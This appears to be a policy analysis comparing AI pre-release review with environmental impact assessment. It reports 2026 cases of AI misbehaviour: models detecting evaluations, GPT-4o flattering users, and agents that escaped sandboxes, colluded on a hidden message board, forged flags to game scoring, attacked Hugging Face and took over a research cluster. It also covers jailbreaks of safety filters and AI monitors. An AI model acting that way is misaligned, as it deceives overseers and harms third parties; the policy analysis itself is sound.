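Hacking ability is easier to measure than misalignment, but forecasts of it have not been much better. Two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index. It placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived in November 2026 rather than April. The seven-month gap is longer than any waiting period in the American plans of 2026.

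Some early comparisons had missed the jump in hacking ability, partly because testers had used an early version of the model that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to reveal a large difference. The gap became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

The index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance was in finding unknown weaknesses, which is a separate skill. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and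 raised four false alarms.

### Models that recognise a test

A test helps predict harm only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in normal use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could, for each model, identify the test prompt in a pair of one test and one ordinary prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger models also seem better at recognising tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test.

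An internal difference does not prove that a model acts differently when it recognises a test. But if the model does behave better then, testers will underestimate the danger, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error. In March 2026, METR made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). Environmental scientists have many problems with measurement, but not this one, because a river does not respond to being tested.

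### Faults and abilities that appeared after release

Developers have also missed faults without any deception by the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's own tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

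Abilities can also be discovered after a model is released. In 2022 researchers added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for an OpenAI model that was already on the market. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 18 to 79 percent, with no change to the model itself. A tester who had asked the questions without those words would have accurately recorded 18 percent but badly underestimated what users could get the model to do.

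Forecasts can also fail because a safeguard doesn't work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. It then raised its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". An audit of the model's abilities would not have found the gap. As in the Western Australian study, someone had to check separately whether the precautions were working.

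### What clean tests can prove

Suppose testers give a model *n* independent tasks and see no dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out every rate that would make this probability less than 5 percent. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore given by:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

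The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate may still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million uses.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate with ten million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 per million | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 3,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 30 a day |
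| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 1 every 100 days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. At ten million uses a day, it would occur about 100 times on the first day.

The tests must also be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and run 100 slightly different versions of each, they have 10,000 results. But if the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, those results count as only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 300 to about 30,000 failures per million.

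Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a hacking evaluation that should have kept them isolated. METR investigated the following month and found that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single agent's failure rate would have been a poor predictor of what happened.

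The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 10,000 tests were short tasks, but in real use 10 percent of tasks take an agent hours, and 1 in 100 of those fails. Even if the model never fails at anything else, the overall rate is 1,000 failures per million tasks, more than three times the calculated limit. Testers could run a million more short tasks without seeing any of these failures.

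The calculation fits attackers particularly badly because they do not use a model at random. If a safeguard fails in one attempt in a million, an attacker who automates three million independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting past it. The attacker may then be able to repeat the successful request or sell it to others.

### Why a model is harder to predict than a dam

The environmental forecasts were often inaccurate even though a dam or mine stays roughly as its engineers designed it. Operators may change how much water a dam releases, and owners may enlarge a mine, but these changes are usually slow and easy to see. Most of the uncertainty is about how the surroundings, such as a river or a herd of deer, will respond.

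A reviewer of an AI model has to predict both how the model will change and how people will respond to it. The developer may retrain it next month. A customer may connect it to a payment system or a laboratory robot that did not exist during the review. Attackers may find and share requests that its safeguards miss, so a failure that was rare in the tests can quickly become common.

Reviewers of AI have a large advantage over reviewers of projects such as dams, because they can copy a model and test it millions of times before release. Their forecasts of frequent failures in ordinary tasks could therefore be considerably better than a typical forecast in an impact statement. The advantage is much smaller for failures that depend on months of use, millions of users or a determined opponent, since testers can imitate those conditions only roughly.

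### Learning during a staged release

Supporters of staged release reply that a developer need not predict everything if it can learn from early use. Under the staged release of Larkspur, for example, 100 vetted organisations would get access 60 days before everyone else. If each ran 10,000 tasks a day, the developer would see 60 million real tasks. If the tasks were independent and none failed, the highest plausible failure rate would be one in 20 million. That is 6,000 times lower than the limit from 10,000 tests without a failure.

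This works only if somebody notices the failures. If the developer's monitors catch a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*), or one in 10 million if they catch half. The developer can estimate *d* by planting bad actions in the record and counting how many the monitors catch, though real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Companies typically use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the text of its reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AISI reports, based on its pre-deployment tests, that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

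Vetted organisations are also a poor sample of all users. Their 60 million tasks would contain plenty of ordinary mistakes but probably very few attempts to build a weapon, so the developer would learn much less about misuse than about accidents from the first stage.

Repeated assessment helps by shortening the period each forecast has to cover. Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An environmental forecast may have to hold for decades. But Mythos Preview moved seven months ahead of the trend in a single release, so a developer would need to assess each major new model as well as reassess at regular intervals.

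The case for staged release is strongest when a few instances of the harm would be tolerable. At a rate of one failure per million tasks, the developer of Larkspur should expect about 60 failures in the first stage. If each failure deletes a file, it is reasonable to accept 60 of them to find the fault before general release. But if a single failure could start an epidemic, 60 is far too many, and someone still has to predict the danger before the first stage. Someone also has to predict the dangers of an open-weight model before release, because nobody can recall it afterward.

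A developer could also make its forecasts easier to audit than most forecasts in impact statements. Before releasing Larkspur, for example, it could predict fewer than one unauthorised action per million tasks in the first 60 days, define an unauthorised action, and say what share its monitors should catch. An outside auditor could compare the forecast with the count on day 61. After ten such releases, a reviewer would have some evidence of how far to trust the developer's next forecast.

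## Does a review change decisions if the reviewer cannot refuse?

A reviewer may predict a model's dangers well and still have no effect on its release. Defenders of impact assessment and advisory testing expect good information to change what developers do, but supporters of licensing think a company with a finished product and a rival close behind will sell it despite a reviewer's warnings.

OpenAI's record includes an example for each answer. The company reported quickly fixing the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. Acting on their unease would have meant delaying a launch because of a vague impression.

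### What impact statements change

After more than fifty years of NEPA, it is still hard to say how often a study changes a project, because nobody sees what the agency would have chosen without one. At Early Winters, the Forest Service rejected the largest resort it had studied, but it might have done so without the study. Agencies have also kept poor records. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that most did not track the staff time or contractors' fees that went into their reviews. Research on British planning has tended to find that assessments change a project's design or conditions more often than they change the decision to approve it.

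Some of the effect comes before anyone writes a full statement. Suppose a planned road would fill 20 hectares of wetland, enough to require a full statement. If the builder reroutes it to fill only two and promises to restore wetland elsewhere, the agency may conclude that no significant effect remains and stop at the shorter environmental assessment. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that this incentive to reduce harm may be one of NEPA's main benefits, but he also complained that agencies rarely checked afterwards whether the promised measures worked.

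The British government erred at Woodlands Park by accepting such promises without making them all binding. An AI law could offer a similar bargain, such as a shorter review for a developer that agrees not to publish its model's weights. The bargain would change behaviour only if the full review were burdensome enough to be worth avoiding and somebody enforced the promise.

### How often lawsuits succeed or delay work

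Estimates of how often people sue over NEPA reviews differ widely. A study by Ruple of 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013, discussed by the Foundation for American Innovation, found about one challenge for every 450 NEPA decisions. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* examines 355 major projects that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018. Before development began, opponents sued over 28 percent of the projects that needed an impact statement and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

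The two findings are compatible because most NEPA decisions are minor. If agencies take 100,000 actions a year and 1,000 of them need a full statement, one challenge per 450 actions makes about 222 lawsuits. If 42 percent of those concern full statements, there are about 93, or roughly 9 for every 100 statements. Large power lines and solar farms are more controversial than the average project that needs a full statement, so a rate of 28 percent for them is plausible. Frontier models would resemble these large projects more than routine road repairs.

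The 42 percent comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of the challenges, whether to full statements or to shorter assessments. Even so, 61 percent of the appealed cases ended at least three years after the agency published the contested permit, and 16 percent ended at least six years after. Ten groups brought 67 percent of the challenges to forest management projects and won 23 percent of them.

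Not all of those years were delay, since work can often continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it. Appeals also take longer than cases that end in a trial court. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* objects that the report miscounts lawsuits and lacks a count of the projects opponents could have challenged, so it cannot show that the rate of lawsuits has risen. The Breakthrough Institute later published a second report, *The Procedural Hangover*, which argues that plaintiffs regularly sue to alter, delay or cancel projects. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) calls the second report better but says its conclusions ignore limits that the report itself admits.

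Research on renewable energy also suggests caution about blaming the review for slow construction. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* cites earlier work in which much of a project's development time fell outside the formal NEPA process. It adds that information on how litigation affects infrastructure is limited.

The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the verdict, and it can change the study without changing the project. An agency worried about losing in court may add pages on every conceivable topic. Agencies that spent longer on an impact statement were less likely to have it challenged, perhaps because they had addressed people's concerns or only because they had left fewer gaps for a lawyer to find.

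*Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor's study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, argues that environmental specialists inside an agency gain influence partly because outsiders can sue it. If he is right, environmental studies and the threat of lawsuits achieve more together than either would alone. *Seven County* weakened that threat in 2025, so comparing projects from before and after the ruling may eventually show how much the studies achieve by themselves. Advisory AI testing is weaker in this respect, because no outsider can sue a developer for ignoring CAISI's advice.

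### Mythos Preview: a company's own decision

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, although no official ordered it to and no law required it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, distribution remained strictly limited until June, when the company launched two successors with the same underlying model. It released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and put Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, on general sale. Anthropic therefore went about two months without selling its best model to the public.

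This is good evidence that a discovery about a model can change its release. It is much weaker evidence that outside review can do so, because the developer made both the discovery and the decision. The danger was also unusually concrete, since the model had reportedly found flaws in real software. A developer might be less willing to give up sales over an ambiguous sign of misalignment.

### The export controls on Fable 5

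Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had by then spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the order when that failed.

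The two sides described the evidence differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

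If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order denied attackers very little. But the tests were the company's own, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet covered nearly all foreigners. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives the weights or source code. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A company challenged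 the order in court on 23 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. He said other agencies had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of others in the department, such as CAISI.

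Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with tests and computing power for research. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

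### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed the names and officials gave feedback.

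OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of the model found bugs in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The model therefore fell below the company's critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI gave its remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release, but attributed the initial restriction to the government's request and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

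CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the government had approved the release. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The law did not require permission, but OpenAI still waited until 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, for general release.

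| Release | Who decided? | On what evidence? | Under what authority? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Its own findings about hacking ability | Control of its own product | Only selected partners got access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then shut out everyone | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment | Export control law, whose reach is disputed | Both models went offline; Anthropic added a filter and made promises |
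| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Previews by OpenAI and unpublished government tests | None beyond the request | Around 20 companies got access 13 days before everyone else |

### Where advice gets its force

In the Early Winters case, Justice Stevens relied on publicity, because a published study warns other people who can act. Similarly, a hospital that learns of a weakness can repair its systems or delay buying a model, but it cannot do so if the finding is classified. Secrecy also leaves the public dependent on the parties to a dispute for information. In the Fable case, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI's own reports were on hold. An embedded evaluator who was free to publish could provide some of the missing information.

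Customers can also put pressure on a developer, but not always towards caution, because they notice when a filter blocks a harmless request and may never notice the attacks it prevents. In September Anthropic said that new safeguards would interrupt some users' cybersecurity work about 60 percent less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes a founder whose company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The reduction may come from more accurate filters rather than weaker ones.

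Courts need a decision to review, such as the export order, which led to a lawsuit within two weeks. If a developer agrees to a request instead, the customers it excludes have no obvious order to challenge. In a liability case, however, a written warning can help a victim prove that the developer knew of a danger. A judge can often order a company to hand over a report that it redacted for commercial reasons. Classified findings are much harder to obtain, so a developer has less reason to fear that they will appear in court.

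Officials can still threaten to use other powers when the findings are secret. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the classified benchmark in the June order pushes companies to take part, because they have to ask to find out whether a model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access. Secrecy therefore weakens pressure that the public can check, but not pressure that depends on officials' discretion.

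### Two readings of 2026

The events of June may suggest that a formal veto is unnecessary. Within four weeks, officials delayed one model, obtained a new safeguard on another and secured promises of earlier testing, all without a licensing law. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, less than the 21 days Senator Warner's bill would give testers. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that the end of the Fable controls indicated there was now a process for American models.

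However, the informal request to Anthropic failed, and the government then issued a binding order backed by penalties. About two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the request it had received. The company said cooperation was the best path to a broad release, and the timing does not prove that it acted out of fear. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The bureau therefore has a veto in reserve, which it could lose if a court decided that remote access is not an export.

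Others conclude that the government needs a defined power. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that even if the Fable order was justified, officials had to improvise with laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

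A statute can require a review and still not require the developer to act on it. Bullock points out that the House draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have punished a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but might not have required it to act on the auditor's findings. The later bill addresses that weakness by including a power to stop a release.

The case for a defined power seems stronger, because the clearest success of informal pressure came just after the government had shown that it could compel a developer to act. A power to stop a release would have covered both June cases, so they do not show that every developer should have to wait for a licence. That power would need limits. If the law had required Commerce to show that Fable gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, a judge could have compared the department's evidence with Anthropic's tests while the models were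 still offline.

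## Can a review come early enough and finish in time?

A government with the power to stop a release still needs the review's findings before the release date. Environmental reviews are slow. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 also involved models that nobody planned to release.

### Comparing the clocks

The latest government-wide figures are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Federal agencies took a median of 2.2 years to complete the full statements they finished in 2024, counted from the notice that opened each study, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Only 41 percent of the 2024 statements were finished within the two-year limit Congress set in 2023, though many had begun before the limit existed. About 99 percent of reviews don't need a full statement. The shorter environmental assessments that the Transportation Department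 both began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took an average of 9.6 months, which excludes any slow ones still unfinished in 2023.

Frontier models arrive much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), and launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated both around 1 September, when OpenAI was preparing to follow July's GPT-5.6 with a model called Astra. The gaps between Anthropic's three dates were 63 and about 84 days, an average of about 74. At that pace, a review would span about one release for every 74 days it lasted.

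| Review or waiting period | Days | Releases spanned, at 74 days each | Generations spanned, at six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median full environmental statement, 2024 | 803 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Legal limit for a full statement | 730 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Average Transportation Department assessment | 292 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Amodei's waiting period, upper figure | 90 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Amodei's waiting period, lower figure | 60 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
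| Executive Order 14409 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Senator Warner's bill | 21 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column accounts for the September models being updates rather than a new generation. Even so, a developer could replace a model four times before an ordinary impact statement on it was ready. The 21-day and 30-day reviews fit easily between releases. A 90-day wait could be longer than the time between releases, so a developer might have its next model ready before it could use the previous one for research.

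Environmental reviews need not take years. In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, the legal scholar Bagley (2026) concludes that most of the cost of the federal system comes from precautions that agencies and developers take against losing in court. An AI review that outsiders could not challenge in court might be much quicker, though it would lose the pressure that lawsuits create. The Interior Department plans to finish full environmental impact statements within a month and has approved one shorter assessment after 14 days, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. Only years of monitoring will show whether such studies miss effects that longer ones would have found.

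### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret code called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model.

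The trouble began during training, on 12 May, when an agent left a note on a server that supplied software to the sandboxes, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not recognise its significance. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents took the server down. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the evaluations resumed.

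On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board over five days. Many of the roughly 1,200 agents that used it had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to forge the flags, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flags, which it did not do. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring.

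On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team discovered the activity only after an alert on 19 July.

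### What a reviewer would have seen

A review before public release would have missed the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, went on general sale on 9 July, but testing it as a product would not have covered the research model or the software server.

A reviewer could not have found the message board before training began, because it did not exist yet. The plans could have shown that supposedly isolated agents shared a server with internet access, and a security specialist might have questioned that. But the specialist might also have approved the plans, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

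A reviewer would have had more evidence during training. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its systems, and unauthorised communication between agents, had both become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the research model. But it used monitors it had improved after the incident, so a reviewer in June would probably have seen weaker evidence.

A review would probably have been most useful just before the July evaluations, when a reviewer could have asked which safeguards would be running. OpenAI used AI monitors to read agents' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

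This matters for proposals that let developers test a model while other uses wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. The Hugging Face attack came out of that kind of testing. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute also led to 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). An exemption for testing therefore needs its own containment rules, and somebody should check the sandbox before the tests start.

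The reviewer would also need much deeper access than most release tests provide. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than 1,000 full transcripts, but their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that embedded evaluators assess training processes as well as finished models.

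### Models that stay inside the company

In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

By November the gap between internal and public models had reportedly grown much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources were anonymous, but there is public evidence of what such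 models can do, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

If companies keep their best models internal, a review triggered by release would examine only the weaker ones. Existing law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, and whether it covers purely internal ones is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to European regulators, but LawAI thinks the more natural trigger was the involvement of Sol, a released model. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. In California, the duty to report depends on whether a model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and public data do not show whether the research model did. LawAI recommends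 that frontier developers report serious incidents involving any of their models, "whether released, internal, or still in training".

Incident reports come after the harm, whereas a waiting period could give a reviewer time to prevent it. Anthropic has voluntarily promised a narrow waiting period, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of ...", the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The promise does not restrict other internal work, and Anthropic itself decides which models qualify.

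*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. It estimates that giving reviewers 60 days with every new AI model would add about four months in total, and giving them 14 days would add 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

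Developers have recently accepted comparable delays without a law requiring them. Anthropic postponed pre-training by six weeks, twice as long as the review in Senator Warner's bill, and Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a kind of post-training, was still on hold in late August.

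### Staff, money and missed deadlines

The number of reviews depends on what triggers them. If every release triggered a review and five frontier developers each released a model every 74 days, a reviewer would receive about 25 a year. CAISI completed its first 40 or so evaluations in about 21 months, or about 23 a year. But only some of those were of unreleased frontier models, and 25 full reviews would probably be more work than a year of CAISI's evaluations.

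If each review takes eight testers 30 days, as in the earlier example, 25 reviews a year would occupy about 16 testers. Adding a review before each training run and another before internal use could triple the number of reviews to 75 and require about 49 testers, even if models arrived at regular intervals and testers took no time off. If each tester cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and secure facilities, 75 reviews would cost about $25 million a year. That is more than CAISI's $15 million budget but a quarter of the $100 million implied by the draft House bill.

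The European bodies started with more resources. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The European Commission said in 2024 that its new AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but these include lawyers, economists and administrators, who have many duties besides testing models. The three governments could divide the testing, since a model's hacking ability doesn't vary by country, but they would have to share some secret methods.

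A review can still run late, and the law has to specify what happens then. A US agency that misses a NEPA deadline must appear in an annual report to Congress, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*, but the project is not automatically approved. By contrast, under OpenAI's blueprint, if the review misses its deadline, the developer may release the model.

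The better rule depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. The limited extension Khan suggests is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw the model if the late findings are bad. A developer that wants to publish the weights should have to wait for the findings. Staff could keep using the model internally under the restrictions that applied during testing.

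### Which changes would need a new review?

Developers change their models so often that no staff could keep up with a full review of every version. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions, as Khan notes, but it does not propose any. Infrastructure law offers three ways to save time, and each would need a definition suited to AI.

Routine changes could be excluded from review. American agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). A change to a model could count as routine if the developer adds no tools or permissions, weakens no safeguard, and repeats a standard set of tests without a significant change in the results. The developer's own description of the change as routine would not be enough. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users looked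 routine and passed the company's tests, so an exclusion should also lapse if expert testers or early users report a problem.

A programmatic review could cover what a family of models shares, such as weight security, sandboxes and monitoring. Each version would then need tests only of its own abilities and behaviour. *NEPA insights* (2026), by the environmental group CATF, found that full statements building on an earlier programmatic review took less time than standard ones. But only about 12 percent of the studies it examined (161 of 1,326) were programmatic or built on a programmatic review, and agencies may have chosen simpler projects for this approach.

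A model family's review could also become outdated as new versions grow more capable. Under annawang's proposal, a new wait begins when any version is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete a wait. Suppose "substantially" means a 50 percent increase in the length of hacking task a model can complete, and each update increases that length by 15 percent. The third update would trigger a new wait, because 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.52. If the rule compared each update only with the previous one, none would trigger a wait.

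A 50 percent threshold would not save much work at the current pace. The UK institute estimated in February that task length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by half in about 12 weeks, which is roughly the gap between releases. A 100 percent threshold would require a new review about every second release.

Significant changes could require a supplement. Supplements are uncommon in environmental law, where agencies issued final supplements for 106 actions from 2019 to 2024. They would be much more common for AI, partly because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Removing those instructions and that software is therefore a significant change. Letting a model reason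 for much longer about a task is also significant, since the agents behind the July attack used an unusually large amount of reasoning.

LawAI argues that incident reporting should depend on observable events rather than a developer's opinion of the risk. The same approach would make it clearer when the developer of the invented model Larkspur needed a new review.

| Change to Larkspur | Review needed |
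|---|---|
| A filter blocks more dangerous requests | None, if standard tests show no other significant change |
| Retraining adds less than 50 percent to the longest hacking task since the last full review | Short review that relies on the family's review |
| Retraining adds 50 percent or more | Full review of abilities and behaviour |
| The model gets internet access, payment tools or a way to contact other agents | Supplement on what it could now do |
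| The model may reason ten times as long about each task | Supplement on persistence and rule-breaking |
| Staff switch off safeguards for a test | Supplement on containment, before the test |
| The company publishes the weights | Full review, with no automatic permission |

These rules would need an exception for emergencies. Under annawang's proposal, an auditor could let a developer use one named version early to respond to a specific incident, such as an attack by another model.

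A model's unauthorised connection to the internet should also trigger a supplement. If the connection on 26 May had started a 30-day review, with training and testing on hold, the review would have ended on 25 June, almost two weeks before the agents rebuilt their message board. But the reviewer would have relied on OpenAI to report the connection, and within OpenAI the warning signs had not reached the people leading the response in July.
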